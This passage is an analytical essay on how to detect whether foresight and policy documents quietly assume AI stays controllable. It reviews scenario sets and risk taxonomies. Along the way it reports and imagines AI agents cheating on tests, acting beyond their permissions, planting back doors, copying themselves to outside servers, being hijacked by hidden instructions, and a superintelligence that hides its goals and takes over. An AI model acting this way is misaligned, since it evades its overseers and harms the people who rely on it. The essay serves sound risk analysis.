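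The word "tool" and most of the verbs in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay would count as the first sign of an implicit assumption that AI stays controllable. But they argue for this premise, even though they describe the essay as stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition. They explain why people would notice faults and how people would correct them, and a critic can dispute each step.

The main reply is the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group, which expects AI to start improving itself rapidly within two to ten years, agrees that control is valuable while AI is close to human level. In its published scenario, a mediocre control system helps humanity survive. The group also accepts that control might work indefinitely if AI stayed that limited, but argues that it will fail against systems far more capable than people. A good password stops ordinary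 criminals but not a national intelligence service. Intelligence services therefore check their staff's loyalty as well as securing their computers, and the group thinks advanced AI will require the equivalent of loyalty checks, which is alignment.

It also disputes the idea that organisations adopt AI cautiously, arguing that the boldest users set the pace. Its example is an untested update to the chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours before its owner took it down, then soon put it back. The example partly supports both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a chatbot to prove itself in less important work before reaching millions of people, and Grok had not. But people noticed the problem and could switch the chatbot off.

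The disagreement is therefore mostly about how capable AI will become. The negation test shows which advice depends on the answer. If AI systems do become too capable to control, better cybersecurity and stronger infrastructure would still be worth having, but the advice not to restrict access to powerful AI would lose its support. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that wide access could release an uncontrollable superintelligence if they are wrong. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a forum reply from 2026, flatly rejects their view of AI but suggests that their policy conclusions may be correct for other reasons.

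Narayanan (2026) made the condition clearer in a later keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, saying that the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced an institute that will try to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. They describe alignment as only one of many defences and want resilience, society's capacity to cope with harm, to become central. They have thus named a development that would make them reconsider the framework, much like the warning signs in Dewar's Assumption-Based Planning.

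Some foresight documents use the phrase "normal technology" only for its economics. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan observed in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, named after their essay, that many people accept their account of slow economic change but not their views on safety. The two rest on different arguments. Slow adoption delays the effect on jobs, but an attacker doesn't have to wait for a whole organisation to change its habits. When a labour outlook cites them on the pace of adoption, that citation is not an argument that AI will stay controllable.

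### Autonomy that people grant and autonomy that nobody grants

Consultants and governments now describe AI as an agent or a digital employee as well as a tool. They write about AI that plans, buys, negotiates and supervises other AI. These documents often cover only AI that acts on someone's behalf, but a reader who has learned to look for words like "harness" and "deploy" may take the new language as a sign that they also cover AI that acts for itself. A human employee can misread instructions, cut corners or steal, and descriptions of digital employees usually leave out these possibilities.

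Autonomy is granted when a person or organisation lets an AI system act without approval, within some limits. It is ungranted when the system exceeds those limits or pursues something nobody asked for. "By 2029, agents will reorder stock without human approval" describes granted autonomy, however independent the agents sound. "Some agents will hide failed orders to protect their performance scores" describes ungranted autonomy. "Companies must set strict permissions for agents" falls in between, because it addresses limits but may still assume that agents will respect them.

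In May 2026, Google announced a project that involved both autonomy granted by people and autonomy taken without permission. It said a team of AI agents had built an operating system for about $900. Kapoor and Narayanan, with three co-authors, examined the announcement. According to Google, the final run needed no further guidance or corrections from a person, so the company had granted the agents a great deal of autonomy. In an earlier run, the agents had appeared to cheat, which nobody had permitted. Google noticed, added measures against cheating and ran the task again, so the assumption that AI stays controllable held. Google did not publish the logs or define what it counted as human intervention, so outsiders can't easily tell how independent the agents were.

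An AI can take autonomy it wasn't granted while doing exactly what its company wants, for example by using a password it was never supposed to have. If Anyone Builds It cites the case of OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. The model was still trying to do its task, but in a way its testers had not offered. Readers should therefore ask how an AI pursues its goals as well as what those goals are.

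An AI system's permissions can also expand without anyone deciding to extend them. Branwen describes American drone operators whose workload was gradually leading them to approve decisions without scrutiny. A person still formally makes every decision, but the system has more autonomy in practice than anyone intended. A reader can easily miss this passive loss of control in a document that repeatedly promises "human oversight".

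Some invented numbers show how much less a reader can now infer from whether a document describes AI only as a tool. Suppose that a few years ago 90% of documents whose authors assumed AI would stay controllable described it only as a tool, compared with 45% of other documents. Tool-only language then doubled the odds that the authors made this assumption, and its absence cut the odds to less than a fifth of their starting value. Now suppose that the fashion for agents has reduced the two figures to 50% and 40%. Tool-only language multiplies the odds by only 1.25, and its absence multiplies them by 0.83, so a reader who starts at 50% moves to 56% or 45%. The bigger change is that talk of agents, which used to suggest that the authors had thought about control, now suggests very little.

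### When tool language is innocent

Calling AI a tool is sometimes accurate. A report can call translation software a tool without assuming anything about more advanced AI if officials already use the software and it does nothing until someone pastes in a text. But if the same report recommends staffing levels for 2035 and still describes AI as software that waits for a text, it is basing its picture of future AI on a current product that may no longer be typical by then. The negation test can then show whether the staffing advice depends on that picture.

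Other authors choose the language deliberately. After President Trump told the United Nations that AI should be called "super intelligence", *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) argued that the usual vocabulary distorts how people understand these systems and misdirects public concern. Writers who agree with Sinha may avoid describing AI as an agent because they considered the idea and rejected it. They may still leave unstated the premise that people will stay in charge if they do not explain why they expect it, but it would be wrong to conclude that they never thought about it.

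Another ordinary reason to describe AI as a tool is to keep people responsible for decisions. A ministry may insist on writing that "officials use AI to decide claims" so that nobody can blame the software for a bad decision. That wording makes the officials answerable for the result, but it doesn't show that they could have noticed the mistake.

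## Whom the document blames for harm

Some foresight documents list many harms from AI but blame every one on a human user. This is the second sign of an implicit assumption that AI stays controllable. For example, a terrorist designs a virus with AI, a fraudster clones a voice, or an official pastes secret files into a public chatbot. In each example the system does what its user wants, so the obvious remedies are policing and training. Such documents describe no case in which someone has to notice that an AI system has gone wrong, or correct it.

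### Misuse, accident and structure

Analysts used to divide AI risks into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, added structural risk. They count any unethical use of AI as misuse, and they use "accident" to mean roughly a malfunction, such as a self-driving car misreading the road. Structural risk arises when a technology changes people's circumstances and incentives, or when existing incentives push people to build or use it dangerously.

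Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them, but their schedules interlocked so tightly that governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. This may have helped bring on the war, though historians still argue about it.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe separate structural risk from misuse and accidents by asking whether the danger would have been much smaller if one person had behaved differently. For example, a malicious user might have lost access, or an engineer might have been more careful. If that would have made the danger much smaller, the harm is misuse or an accident. If the danger would have been about the same, the main cause is structural. The boundaries are loose, and a later forum post, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, treats some structural risks as overlapping with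 misuse and accidents.

Of the three kinds of harm, only accidents require an AI system to do something unintended. Terrorism, monopolies, unemployment and an arms race could all happen in a world where AI always obeys, so a report that warns of all four may still assume that AI stays controllable. The exception is passive loss of control, a structural harm that contradicts this assumption even if each system works as designed.

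### The MIT AI Risk Repository

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere have built a more detailed classification from existing lists of AI risks (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026, *The AI risk repository*). Their search produced 17,288 articles. They screened 7,945 of these, using software that learned from their choices which articles to show next, and read 91 in full. Forty-three qualified, and the team later added another 31 suggested by experts. From these 74 documents they copied 1,725 risks, keeping the original wording where they could.

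Their causal taxonomy classifies each risk by three factors:

- Entity: whether a human or an AI system causes the risk by a decision or action. A category called "other" covers harm that arises from the interaction of the two, and cases where the cause is unclear.
- Intent: whether the harm is an expected or an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal.
- Timing: whether the risk occurs before or after people start using the system.

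The latest version of the repository dates from December 2025, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). Slattery and colleagues could classify 1,480 of its risks by cause. They attributed 42% of these to AI systems, 38% to humans and 21% to "other" (percentages are rounded). Intentional and unintentional risks each made up 35%, and the intent behind the rest was unclear.

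These figures show what people write about, not how often harm happens. They also depend on individual judgement, since one reviewer classified each risk, consulting the team where necessary. Nobody has yet formally tested whether outsiders would classify the risks the same way.

The team's earlier preprint, *The AI Risk Repository* (2024), has a more useful benchmark for a reader looking for missing harms. Its 2025 version covers 65 documents, 61 of which attribute at least one risk to AI. Two of the other four contain no risks that the team could classify by cause, and a third, by Marchal and colleagues, is a study of misuse. Documents that set out to classify AI risks therefore rarely omit harm caused by AI itself. Foresight documents seldom have that aim, so the omission would be less surprising in them.

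### Coding the harms in a real document

A reader can adapt the MIT taxonomy to a single foresight document. Timing matters less here, but the reader also needs to ask whether the system acted as intended.

1. Copy out every harm in the document, including the annexes, in the authors' words. Split sentences that contain two harms, and count repeated harms once.
2. Record who causes each harm: a human, an AI system or "other". Follow the authors' account even if it seems wrong.
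3. Record whether whoever causes the harm expects it.
4. Record whether the AI system acts as its developer or user intended.
5. Divide the number of harms in each category by the total. Keep unclear cases in the total, because leaving them out makes the other shares look more certain than they are.

In March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held a one-day workshop on AI and national security with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people took part, including intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. CIGI published the results in 2026 as *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota. The executive summary opens with six harms, which are coded in the table.

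| Harm | Who causes it | Expected? | AI acts as intended? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical attacks or cyberattacks by rogue actors | Human | Yes | Yes | Misuse |
| National decline from adopting AI too slowly | Human | No | Yes | Structural |
| Displacement of people from decisions by excessive adoption | Human | No | Yes | Structural |
| War from competition between AI superpowers | Human | Unclear | Yes | Structural |
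| Tyranny by whoever controls the AI | Human | Yes | Yes | Misuse |
| Existential threat from a rogue superintelligence | AI | Yes, by the AI | No | Loss of control |

Humans cause five of the six harms, and AI causes one. The last row shows why the added question is necessary. The MIT definition counts the harm from a rogue superintelligence as intentional because the AI expects it, even though its makers never wanted it. A reader who looked only for unintentional harms would miss the one that most plainly contradicts the premise that AI stays controllable.

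Cass-Beggs and da Mota attribute far more harm to AI in the scenarios themselves. In the last scenario, an artificial superintelligence pretends to share people's aims. It pays, threatens or persuades some of them to work for it, sabotages its rivals, and finally destroys or disempowers humanity. Cass-Beggs and da Mota advise governments to recognise that in this case "the AI is the enemy". In a less extreme scenario, Precarious Precipice, AI agents are mostly controllable but not fully reliable, and the risk of catastrophic accidents in finance, defence and air traffic control is growing. Workshop participants who discussed this scenario also worried that agents might collude.

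In the other scenarios, people cause most of the harm. AI Stall is full of disinformation, biological weapons and cheap autonomous drones, but Cass-Beggs and da Mota state at the outset that control over AI has greatly improved. In Hypercompetition and Hyperpower, people control superintelligent systems and may use them for war or tyranny. The authors write that such control is unlikely, at least if superintelligence arrives soon, but they include it because some companies and policymakers hope for it.

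The document deliberately varies the controllability premise by making how far people can control AI one of its three main uncertainties. Its advice also reflects the possibility that control could fail. Cass-Beggs and da Mota want governments to prevent anyone from developing AI that matches or exceeds human abilities until a legitimate process has found the risk tolerable. The 17% share would have been a poor guide to this. The second sign depends on whether the share is zero and whether the authors work out the consequences of the harms they attribute to AI. A document could attribute half its harms to AI and still assume control if those harms were all chatbot errors that staff corrected the same day.

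The CIGI scenarios include little about a world full of ordinary AI agents that are hard to control, apart from the accidents in Precarious Precipice. They cover only a few of the 30 possible combinations of AI progress (five levels), control (two levels) and number of leading developers (three options). They pair low controllability only with superintelligence, partly because control seems easier for weaker systems and partly because controllable systems spread faster and so create more opportunities for misuse. A world of hard-to-control ordinary agents deserves its own scenario, because a system doesn't have to be superintelligent to act without permission. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not superintelligent, partly because it pushed ahead with tasks it had not been given permission to do.

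### Harms that are hard to classify

Suppose a ministry's outlook lists ten harms. Seven are plainly misuse, and the others are over-reliance, bias and a hijacked AI agent. A reader who traces those three back to people will attribute 100% of the harms to humans, while a reader who attributes them to AI will get 70%. Those three judgement calls determine whether the sign appears, so readers should agree on rules before they start and report how much the result depends on those rules.

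When over-reliance causes harm, such as when a doctor follows an AI system's bad advice, one reader blames the doctor and another blames the system. The harm is unintentional, and its cause is usually best coded as "other" because it requires both the bad advice and the doctor's decision to follow it. Whether the AI acted as intended depends on the details. A medical system that recommends a dangerous dose does not, but a companion chatbot that makes a lonely person dependent on it may be doing what its developer wanted. If the only proposed remedy for wrong advice is to tell users to be more careful, the document accepts that AI makes mistakes but assumes that people can learn to catch them.

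The MIT preprint uses bias as an example of both intentional and unintentional risk. If an employer sets up a system to reject older applicants, the cause is human and the harm is intentional, because the system is being misused. If a system learns to reject them from incomplete data, and nobody wanted this, the cause is AI and the harm is unintentional, because the system has malfunctioned. Readers still disagree about the second kind of case because people chose the data, and some would add that the system did what its developers asked, which was to imitate past decisions. Readers can settle most of these disputes by following the account given in the document they are classifying. If the only account is that "AI may reproduce society's prejudices", "other" is the safer label.

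An entry for unintentional bias shows that the authors have imagined AI doing something unwanted. It is weak evidence that they have questioned whether AI will stay controllable, since they may assume that an audit will find the bias and developers will remove it.

A hijacked AI agent fits the definitions of both misuse and malfunction. If an attacker hides instructions in an email, and the agent that reads it sends out a company's customer list, this is misuse because the attacker causes harm on purpose and the agent does what the attacker wants. It is also a malfunction because neither the developer nor the company using the agent intended it. One set of British government scenarios combines malfunction and malicious use on a single axis, which avoids choosing between them but hides the difference. It is better to record a human cause and an intentional harm, then answer "no" to whether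 the AI acted as its developer or user intended. This keeps the attacker responsible and still shows that the company lost control of its agent.

The word "accident" doesn't tell readers whether a system malfunctioned. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021) is about malfunctions, in which fragile machine-learning systems fail unpredictably, but people also use the word when the system did nothing unexpected. For example, Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018, which observers at first blamed on the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly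 thinking of cutting the project. By this account, the death was the unintended result of a human decision made under structural pressures.

People also disagree about whether calling something an accident excuses anyone. Under the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one commenter read the post as placing negligence between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. A reader should therefore ignore the word and look for what failed. The accidents in the CIGI scenarios come from agents that are "not fully reliable", so AI is the cause. If a report mentions "AI accidents" without giving details, the cause is unclear.

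Competition between firms or states can cause harm without any faulty AI system. Two governments with perfectly obedient AI can still frighten each other into a war. Responsibility is hard to assign in such cases, and *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a review of 86 academic documents, found that risks on this scale rarely have a single source. The cause is usually coded as human, and the intent as unclear unless the document specifies it. Many authors also write that firms in a race will release unsafe systems. If they describe what those systems do, the reader should add a separate entry with AI as the cause. If they only call the systems "unsafe", one reader will see a malfunction and another only a reckless company, and that difference is worth recording.

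### Other reasons for a misuse-only list

A security ministry may write only about misuse because its job is to watch hostile states, criminals and terrorists. This explanation is often right, but authors with a security brief can still write about faulty AI. Canadian intelligence analysts wrote in the Privy Council Office's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Inventory* (2023) that threat actors compound a set of "baseline risks", so they did not treat attackers as the only source of danger. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, devoted a working paper, *Off Target* (2026), to the problems misaligned AI creates for national security. The CIGI workshop also had a security brief.

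The terms of the commission are the best evidence of why a report lists only misuse of AI. If they specify "threats from hostile actors", the list reveals almost nothing about the assumptions behind it. If they specify "risks to national security from AI", the omission of other harms is harder to explain. The reader can also check how the report treats other technologies. If it covers power cuts caused by faulty software and a cable broken by a storm, but only criminals and spies in its discussion of AI, then its remit evidently includes failures without an enemy and cannot explain why it lists none for AI.

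Authors may instead have considered malfunction and judged it less likely or less urgent than misuse. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed national security professionals in 2026. *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) reports that 72% ranked misuse by adversaries among the top three threats, which put it in first place. But according to the institute's announcement, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a majority also considered the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe to be at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. AI-caused catastrophes could include those that people cause with AI, so this is imperfect evidence, but it suggests that experts can rank misuse first without believing that everything else is under control.

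A judgement about likelihood usually appears as a ranking, a probability, or a sentence explaining that current systems have too little access to do much damage. Such a judgement may be reasonable for the next 18 months but not for 2035. If the authors state their reason in the document, they have argued for the premise, and a critic can dispute it. If they do not, their notes, interviews or other publications may still show that they considered malfunction. In that case they did not overlook it, but the premise remains unstated in the document.

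Whether the omission matters depends on the recommendations. Suppose a ministry lists only misuse as a source of harm and recommends that laboratories check who is ordering dangerous DNA. That advice is sound whether or not AI stays controllable. But suppose the ministry also recommends letting AI agents defend hospital networks and disconnect any computer that looks infected, with no person on duty overnight. A faulty agent could then shut down an intensive care unit without an attacker being involved. This second recommendation depends on the ministry's own AI staying controllable, which the ministry has not considered.

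## Which uncertainties the scenarios vary

Scenario writers choose axes to show what they think is uncertain. The third sign of an implicit assumption that AI stays controllable is that the axes cover only matters such as adoption, jobs and geopolitics. AI then probably does what people intend in every scenario, as it did when the ministry tested its housing benefit plan.

An axis covers control only if one end describes AI systems doing something nobody wanted. Some axes seem to cover control but don't. "Strong or weak regulation" varies what governments do, and authors can easily assume that strong regulation works. "High or low public trust" varies what people believe about AI, and people can be wrong about whether a system is sound.

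### How planners choose their axes

A typical scenario project starts with a workshop where participants list factors that could shape the future of their subject and score each one for importance and uncertainty. Important factors that seem settled, such as an ageing population, go into the background of every scenario, and those that seem uncertain become the critical uncertainties.

Controllability can drop out of the list of uncertainties during scoring, even if every expert thinks it matters. Suppose six experts are advising a transport ministry on AI in 2035, and all of them rate controllability 5 out of 5 for importance. Three are sure that engineers will keep AI systems under control, and three are sure that they won't. When the organisers ask how uncertain the matter is, each expert answers 1 out of 5 because each feels certain. The average is 1, so the organisers treat controllability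 as settled, like the ageing population, even though the experts are evenly split. The organisers would discover the split only if they asked which outcome each expert expects. If they don't ask, they will have to choose which outcome all the scenarios assume, and a ministry that hopes to buy AI systems will probably choose the reassuring one.

The simplest way to turn critical uncertainties into scenarios is a two-by-two grid. Planners pick two uncertainties, draw them as crossing axes, and write a scenario for each quarter. The transport ministry might cross fast or slow adoption with open or restricted trade. Four scenarios are easy to remember and to discuss in an afternoon, but the third-ranked uncertainty gets no axis and appears at best as a detail in one of them.

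Planners also want independent axes, as GO-Science advises, because two factors that always move together leave some quarters of the grid empty. Many experts expect AI to become harder to control as it becomes more capable, so a planner who has already chosen capability as one axis has a legitimate technical reason not to choose controllability as the other. The World Economic Forum has published AI scenarios built on two axes, and the OECD has published a set that varies only AI's capabilities.

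### Combining more than two factors

Morphological analysis lets planners keep more factors. They list the possible outcomes of each factor, form every combination, and discard those that seem implausible. Five factors with two outcomes each give 32 combinations, and nine give 512.

Nine factors with two outcomes each give 512 possible futures, too many to read about one by one, so planners usually judge outcomes in pairs. The nine factors form 36 pairs, and each pair has four combinations of outcomes, which makes 144 judgements. If two outcomes can't plausibly occur together, the planners discard every future that contains both.

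Each time planners rule out a pair of outcomes, they remove a quarter of all the combinations, which is 8 out of 32 or 128 out of 512. If they decide that AI systems of limited ability are unlikely to escape control, they remove every scenario in which progress is slow and control fails. Controllability stays on their list of critical uncertainties, so a reader who checks only the list won't notice that these scenarios are missing.

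Far too many combinations usually remain, so the planners merge similar ones and select a handful, sometimes by a vote. A scenario in which control fails can disappear at this stage because it resembles another in most other ways, or because the voters found something else more interesting. To find out how a set of scenarios treats control, a reader therefore has to trace the set's development from the first list of factors to the finished stories. Two organisations have published enough about their methods for readers to do this.

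### The British government's scenarios

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) is the earlier of the office's two sets of scenarios. The office wrote it in 2023, with advice from more than 70 experts, and published it two years later. The team started with 27 smaller uncertainties and grouped them into five: capability, access, safety, use and geopolitics. Two extremes for each gave 32 combinations. The team tested each outcome against every other and narrowed the combinations to 13, and the experts then voted to help choose the final five scenarios.

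The Government Office for Science also listed developments that it considered fairly certain and assumed in every scenario. For example, AI models would become more capable, and a few companies would stay at or near the front. The list did not include AI remaining under control. Controllability was part of the safety axis, together with alignment, the interpretability of models (how well people can understand how they work inside), their use in unfamiliar settings, and how far people had let AI run critical systems. Misuse was part of the axis for use. Superintelligence was a "wildcard", an unlikely event that planners could use to test their plans.

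The 2023 set therefore varied the premise, but its safety scores did not reliably show which scenarios did so. On a scale from 1 (least safe) to 5, Unpredictable Advanced AI scored 1, AI "Wild West" scored 2, AI Disappoints scored 4, and AI Disrupts the Workforce scored 5. Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge also scored 4, although it is one of the most important scenarios in which control is in doubt. In it, one system may have become so general that nobody can evaluate it for all its uses, while AI is rapidly becoming part of the economy and daily life. When GO-Science turned this scenario into Take-Off in 2026, it lowered the score from 4 to 1, partly to reflect the scenario's themes more accurately, and noted that the old version had also covered misalignment.

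GO-Science used the same method for the June 2026 set, with labour displacement as a sixth axis. It also renamed the "Safety" axis "Security". The axis still covers whether AI will "remain controllable, and act as intended", though a reader skimming the list might think the new name refers only to cybersecurity and that control had been dropped. The axis now also covers how effectively malicious actors will exploit AI, which used to be part of the axis for use. GO-Science includes the new name in its list of changes, but not this move.

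At the bottom of the Security axis, AI systems often act in unintended ways and evade human control, and nobody can fully explain their reasoning. Malfunctions and malicious use are severe and widespread. At the top, the systems act as intended and stay under control, people can understand their reasoning, and malfunctions and malicious use are rarer and milder. The two ends mark the limits of what GO-Science considers plausible for 2030, so even the top score of 5 allows for some misuse. The definition covers intended behaviour and correction directly, and noticing less directly, through whether people can understand a system's reasoning.

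The table gives both the capability and the Security score of each scenario, from 1 to 5.

| Scenario | Capability | Security | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 4 | Agents sometimes delete emails or fall under an attacker's control, with limited damage. Fake media erodes trust in elections. |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 2 | Rogue systems cause service outages and evade shutdown. Attackers generally outpace defenders. |
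| Augmented Growth | 3 | 5 | Dangerous incidents have already happened and led to safer systems. Enforcing safety methods worldwide remains difficult. |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 4 | Systems generally act as intended, but serious incidents of malicious use continue. |
| Take-Off | 5 | 1 | The leading system hides its goals, sabotages attempts to limit its autonomy, and controls critical systems. |

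Take-Off is the familiar story of lost control. The system picked up its goals by accident in training, without its operators realising. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server, but the incident looks isolated and the repairs seem to work. Developers race each other and dismiss the warnings.

Open Frontier is more unusual, because AI progress has slowed and AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks. Models that anyone can download are almost as good as the best private ones, and users can easily remove their safeguards. Occasionally, operators lose control of a system through misalignment, sabotage, or a failure that spreads from one agent to others. Although none of these rogue systems is superintelligent, some have coordinated vast numbers of copies of themselves, gathered resources and become more capable.

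A reader could easily miss the rogue systems in Open Frontier, because GO-Science's summary of that scenario mentions widespread malicious use but leaves them out. Someone who reads just the five summaries will conclude that control fails only in Take-Off. The charts can mislead too. The written description of the Slow Burn chart puts Security at "around 5", while the scenario itself gives 4. The higher score would make Slow Burn, where companies have cut funding for safety research, as secure as Augmented Growth, where scientists have made great progress on safety.

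Combining misuse and malfunction on one axis also allows scenarios to get the same score for different reasons. Slow Burn and Transformation Economy both score 4. In Slow Burn, agents still surprise their operators, but the consequences are small. In Transformation Economy, AI mostly behaves, and the remaining trouble comes from people who use powerful downloadable models to do harm. Similarly, a hypothetical world where AI obeys perfectly but criminals use it everywhere might score 3, as might one where AI often slips out of control but hardly anyone misuses it. The first world needs police, while the second needs better ways to detect and stop faulty systems. Readers can distinguish misuse from malfunction by judging each scenario separately on the four parts of the Security axis: alignment, control, interpretability and malicious use.

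Some of what matters for control is on a different axis. In Transformation Economy, people still approve the most important decisions, but they overrule AI less and less, and their influence gradually fades. GO-Science describes this passive loss of control under labour displacement. It adds that by 2040 people will probably be losing more and more power as they delegate decisions, even if the systems remain secure, so a Security score of 4 is compatible with people slowly giving up control.

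### The Centre for Future Generations

*The future of AI*, published in 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, has five main scenarios with two endings each. It presents them using two variables: whether AI-automated research leads to fast progress or progress is gradual, and whether a single dominant actor or several competitors develop advanced AI. Neither variable concerns whether AI stays under control, so a reader who looked only at these variables would find the third sign.

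The two variables are only a simplified guide to a larger framework. CFG says it chose morphological analysis because the method could handle more dimensions than a two-axis grid. The team started with 25 parameters that might change important decisions. They kept nine that were as independent of each other as possible, leaving out those that were mainly causes or consequences of others on the list. They dropped job loss because it depends largely on how autonomous AI becomes, although GO-Science gave job loss its own axis.

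Each of the nine parameters is a yes-or-no question, so there are 512 combinations. Two of the questions separate what the British Security axis combines:

- Scalable alignment: does anyone know a method that reliably makes AI systems share their developer's goals, even when the systems are too capable for people to judge their work accurately?
- Guardrails against misuse: are the safeguards on closed models and biological design tools good enough to prevent large-scale misuse? CFG counts misuse as large-scale if it causes more than a million deaths or 100 billion in economic damage, or shifts an election result by more than 3%.

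By asking separately whether AI is aligned and whether people can misuse it, planners can describe a world in which terrorists use perfectly aligned AI, or one in which criminals can't misuse AI but it pursues goals of its own. But yes-or-no questions don't allow for partial success. An alignment method that works nine times out of ten would count as a "no", the same as having no method at all.

The finished stories do include failures of control. In Diplomacy, an AI agent called Nova secretly puts back doors into its developer's systems while helping engineers to improve their security. The instance that did this is shut off before it can use them. Months later, a user keeps pressing Nova to make quick profits from cryptocurrency. Nova finds a back door, copies itself to rented servers and starts running scams. The developer is slow to respond, and outside researchers raise the alarm when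 they recognise Nova's style in the scam messages. The developer, the American military's cyber command and cloud companies shut down the copies after the scams have collected about $140,000. Nova did not act as intended and its developer failed to notice, but people could still correct the fault once somebody spotted it.

In one ending of Take-off, most of the advanced AI systems turn out to have been misaligned all along, each in its own way. They wait until they control the economy and the military before they act. They negotiate a compromise among their goals and build a successor to carry it out.

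The two published variables therefore make control look like a smaller part of the set than it is. The British scores for the Knife's Edge scenario made that scenario look safer than its narrative does. Readers can discover either problem only by reading the narratives.

### When control fails only at extreme capability

The parameters show what CFG considered, but it did not vary alignment everywhere. While discarding combinations, it examined a world with neither scalable alignment nor automated AI research (agents that can make the whole research process at least three times faster). The team reasoned that AI in such a world is less likely to become highly capable and act independently, so misalignment is a smaller danger and scalable alignment is "less critical".

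Applied strictly, this rule would remove 128 of the 512 combinations, and somebody would have solved scalable alignment in every remaining world without automated research. CFG can't have meant this, because in Plateau, its scenario of stalled progress, agents cheat on the tests that their developers use to train them. The more natural reading is that the team stopped treating alignment as an important question in slow worlds.

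The scenarios fit that reading. In Diplomacy and Take-off, AI is accelerating AI research, and AI systems escape their developers' control. Plateau has cheating agents and a wave of cyberattacks by people. In Big AI, where a few companies dominate, attackers hide instructions in websites to make agents misbehave, but smaller models watch the agents and step in when necessary, which works well enough. Neither Plateau nor Big AI includes an AI system that people cannot bring back under control.

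This is a conditional form of the controllability premise, in which AI stays controllable unless it becomes extremely capable. The authors vary the premise and may take the danger very seriously, but they assume AI stays controllable in all the ordinary futures. The CIGI scenarios have a similar pattern.

There are good reasons to expect control to depend on capability, since a weaker system can do less damage and is easier to supervise. CFG argues for the premise in the case of slow progress, although the argument does not appear in the scenarios themselves. But the argument is mainly about how dangerous misaligned AI could become. It gives much less reason to expect that ordinary agents will follow instructions, or that a busy office will notice when they don't. The definition of scalable alignment doesn't address these failures either, because it concerns systems whose work people can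 no longer judge accurately. A benefits system that rejects eligible people without anyone noticing can be far less capable than that, and none of the nine parameters covers this kind of failure.

Making loss of control conditional on extreme capability becomes more dangerous when planners choose among the scenarios. A transport ministry may set aside the extreme-capability scenarios because it considers them too remote to affect its plans for the next five years. If control failed only in those scenarios, AI stays controllable in every scenario the ministry has left, even though nobody decided that it always would.

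Some invented probabilities show what this can hide. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI progress takes off, and that the chance of a serious failure of control is 50% if it does and 10% if it doesn't. The overall risk is then 14%, with 5 percentage points coming from futures with a take-off and 9 from futures without one. A planner who assumes that control fails only after a take-off will put the risk at 5% and miss almost two thirds of it. Failures without a take-off would probably be less severe, but a transport ministry could do more about them.

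To check for the conditional form, a reader can sort the scenarios by how capable AI becomes and by whether control holds. For the 2026 British set, the result looks like this:

| AI progress | Control mostly holds | Control fails |
|---|---|---|
| Slows | Slow Burn | Open Frontier |
| Continues | Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy | None |
| Takes off | None | Take-Off |

Because of Open Frontier, the set does not have the conditional form, but there is a gap in the middle row. In both scenarios where AI progress continues at roughly its current rate, systems generally act as intended. People also use AI a great deal in these scenarios. Adoption scores 4 in Augmented Growth and 5 in Transformation Economy, compared with 3 in Open Frontier, so a failure of control could reach further into the economy and public services.

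The conditional form can easily appear when someone reuses a set of scenarios, as the British health department did. According to a case study published by GO-Science, the department assumed that AI would be advanced and kept three scenarios: Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. This was sensible for studying how powerful AI would affect hospitals and care homes, but it removed Open Frontier, so control failed only in Take-Off, the scenario with the most extreme capabilities. The department also redefined Security as whether governance can manage risk without making the country less competitive, which left out whether AI would remain controllable. The hidden goals in Take-Off could still have prompted health officials to consider control, but an official who thought that scenario far-fetched would have had little reason to do so.

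A planner can fill the gap without building a new set of scenarios. GO-Science says points it raises in one scenario may apply to all of them, and encourages departments to test their plans against unexpected shocks. In one of its example shocks, official safety checks fail because nobody can evaluate a general AI system for every use. The health department could add that shock to Transformation Economy, where AI already does most cognitive work and people rarely overrule it, and see which hospital services would keep running.

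## What the document leaves out: autonomy and failures of oversight

The fourth sign that a document implicitly assumes AI stays controllable is an omission. Some documents never describe AI acting on its own, and others do but never describe a failure that people miss. Every report leaves out most possible topics, so it helps to grade the omission by degree rather than mark it as present or absent.

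### Five grades of absence

Suppose a port authority publishes an outlook on AI in 2035. The table orders invented examples from the most complete omission to no omission.

| Grade | What the outlook contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI never acts on its own | Planners ask an AI system where to stack containers, then move them themselves. |
| 2 | AI acts on its own, always as intended | AI runs the cranes all night and puts every container where the port wants it. |
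| 3 | Oversight is mentioned and always works | A supervisor checks the AI's plans each evening and catches every mistake. |
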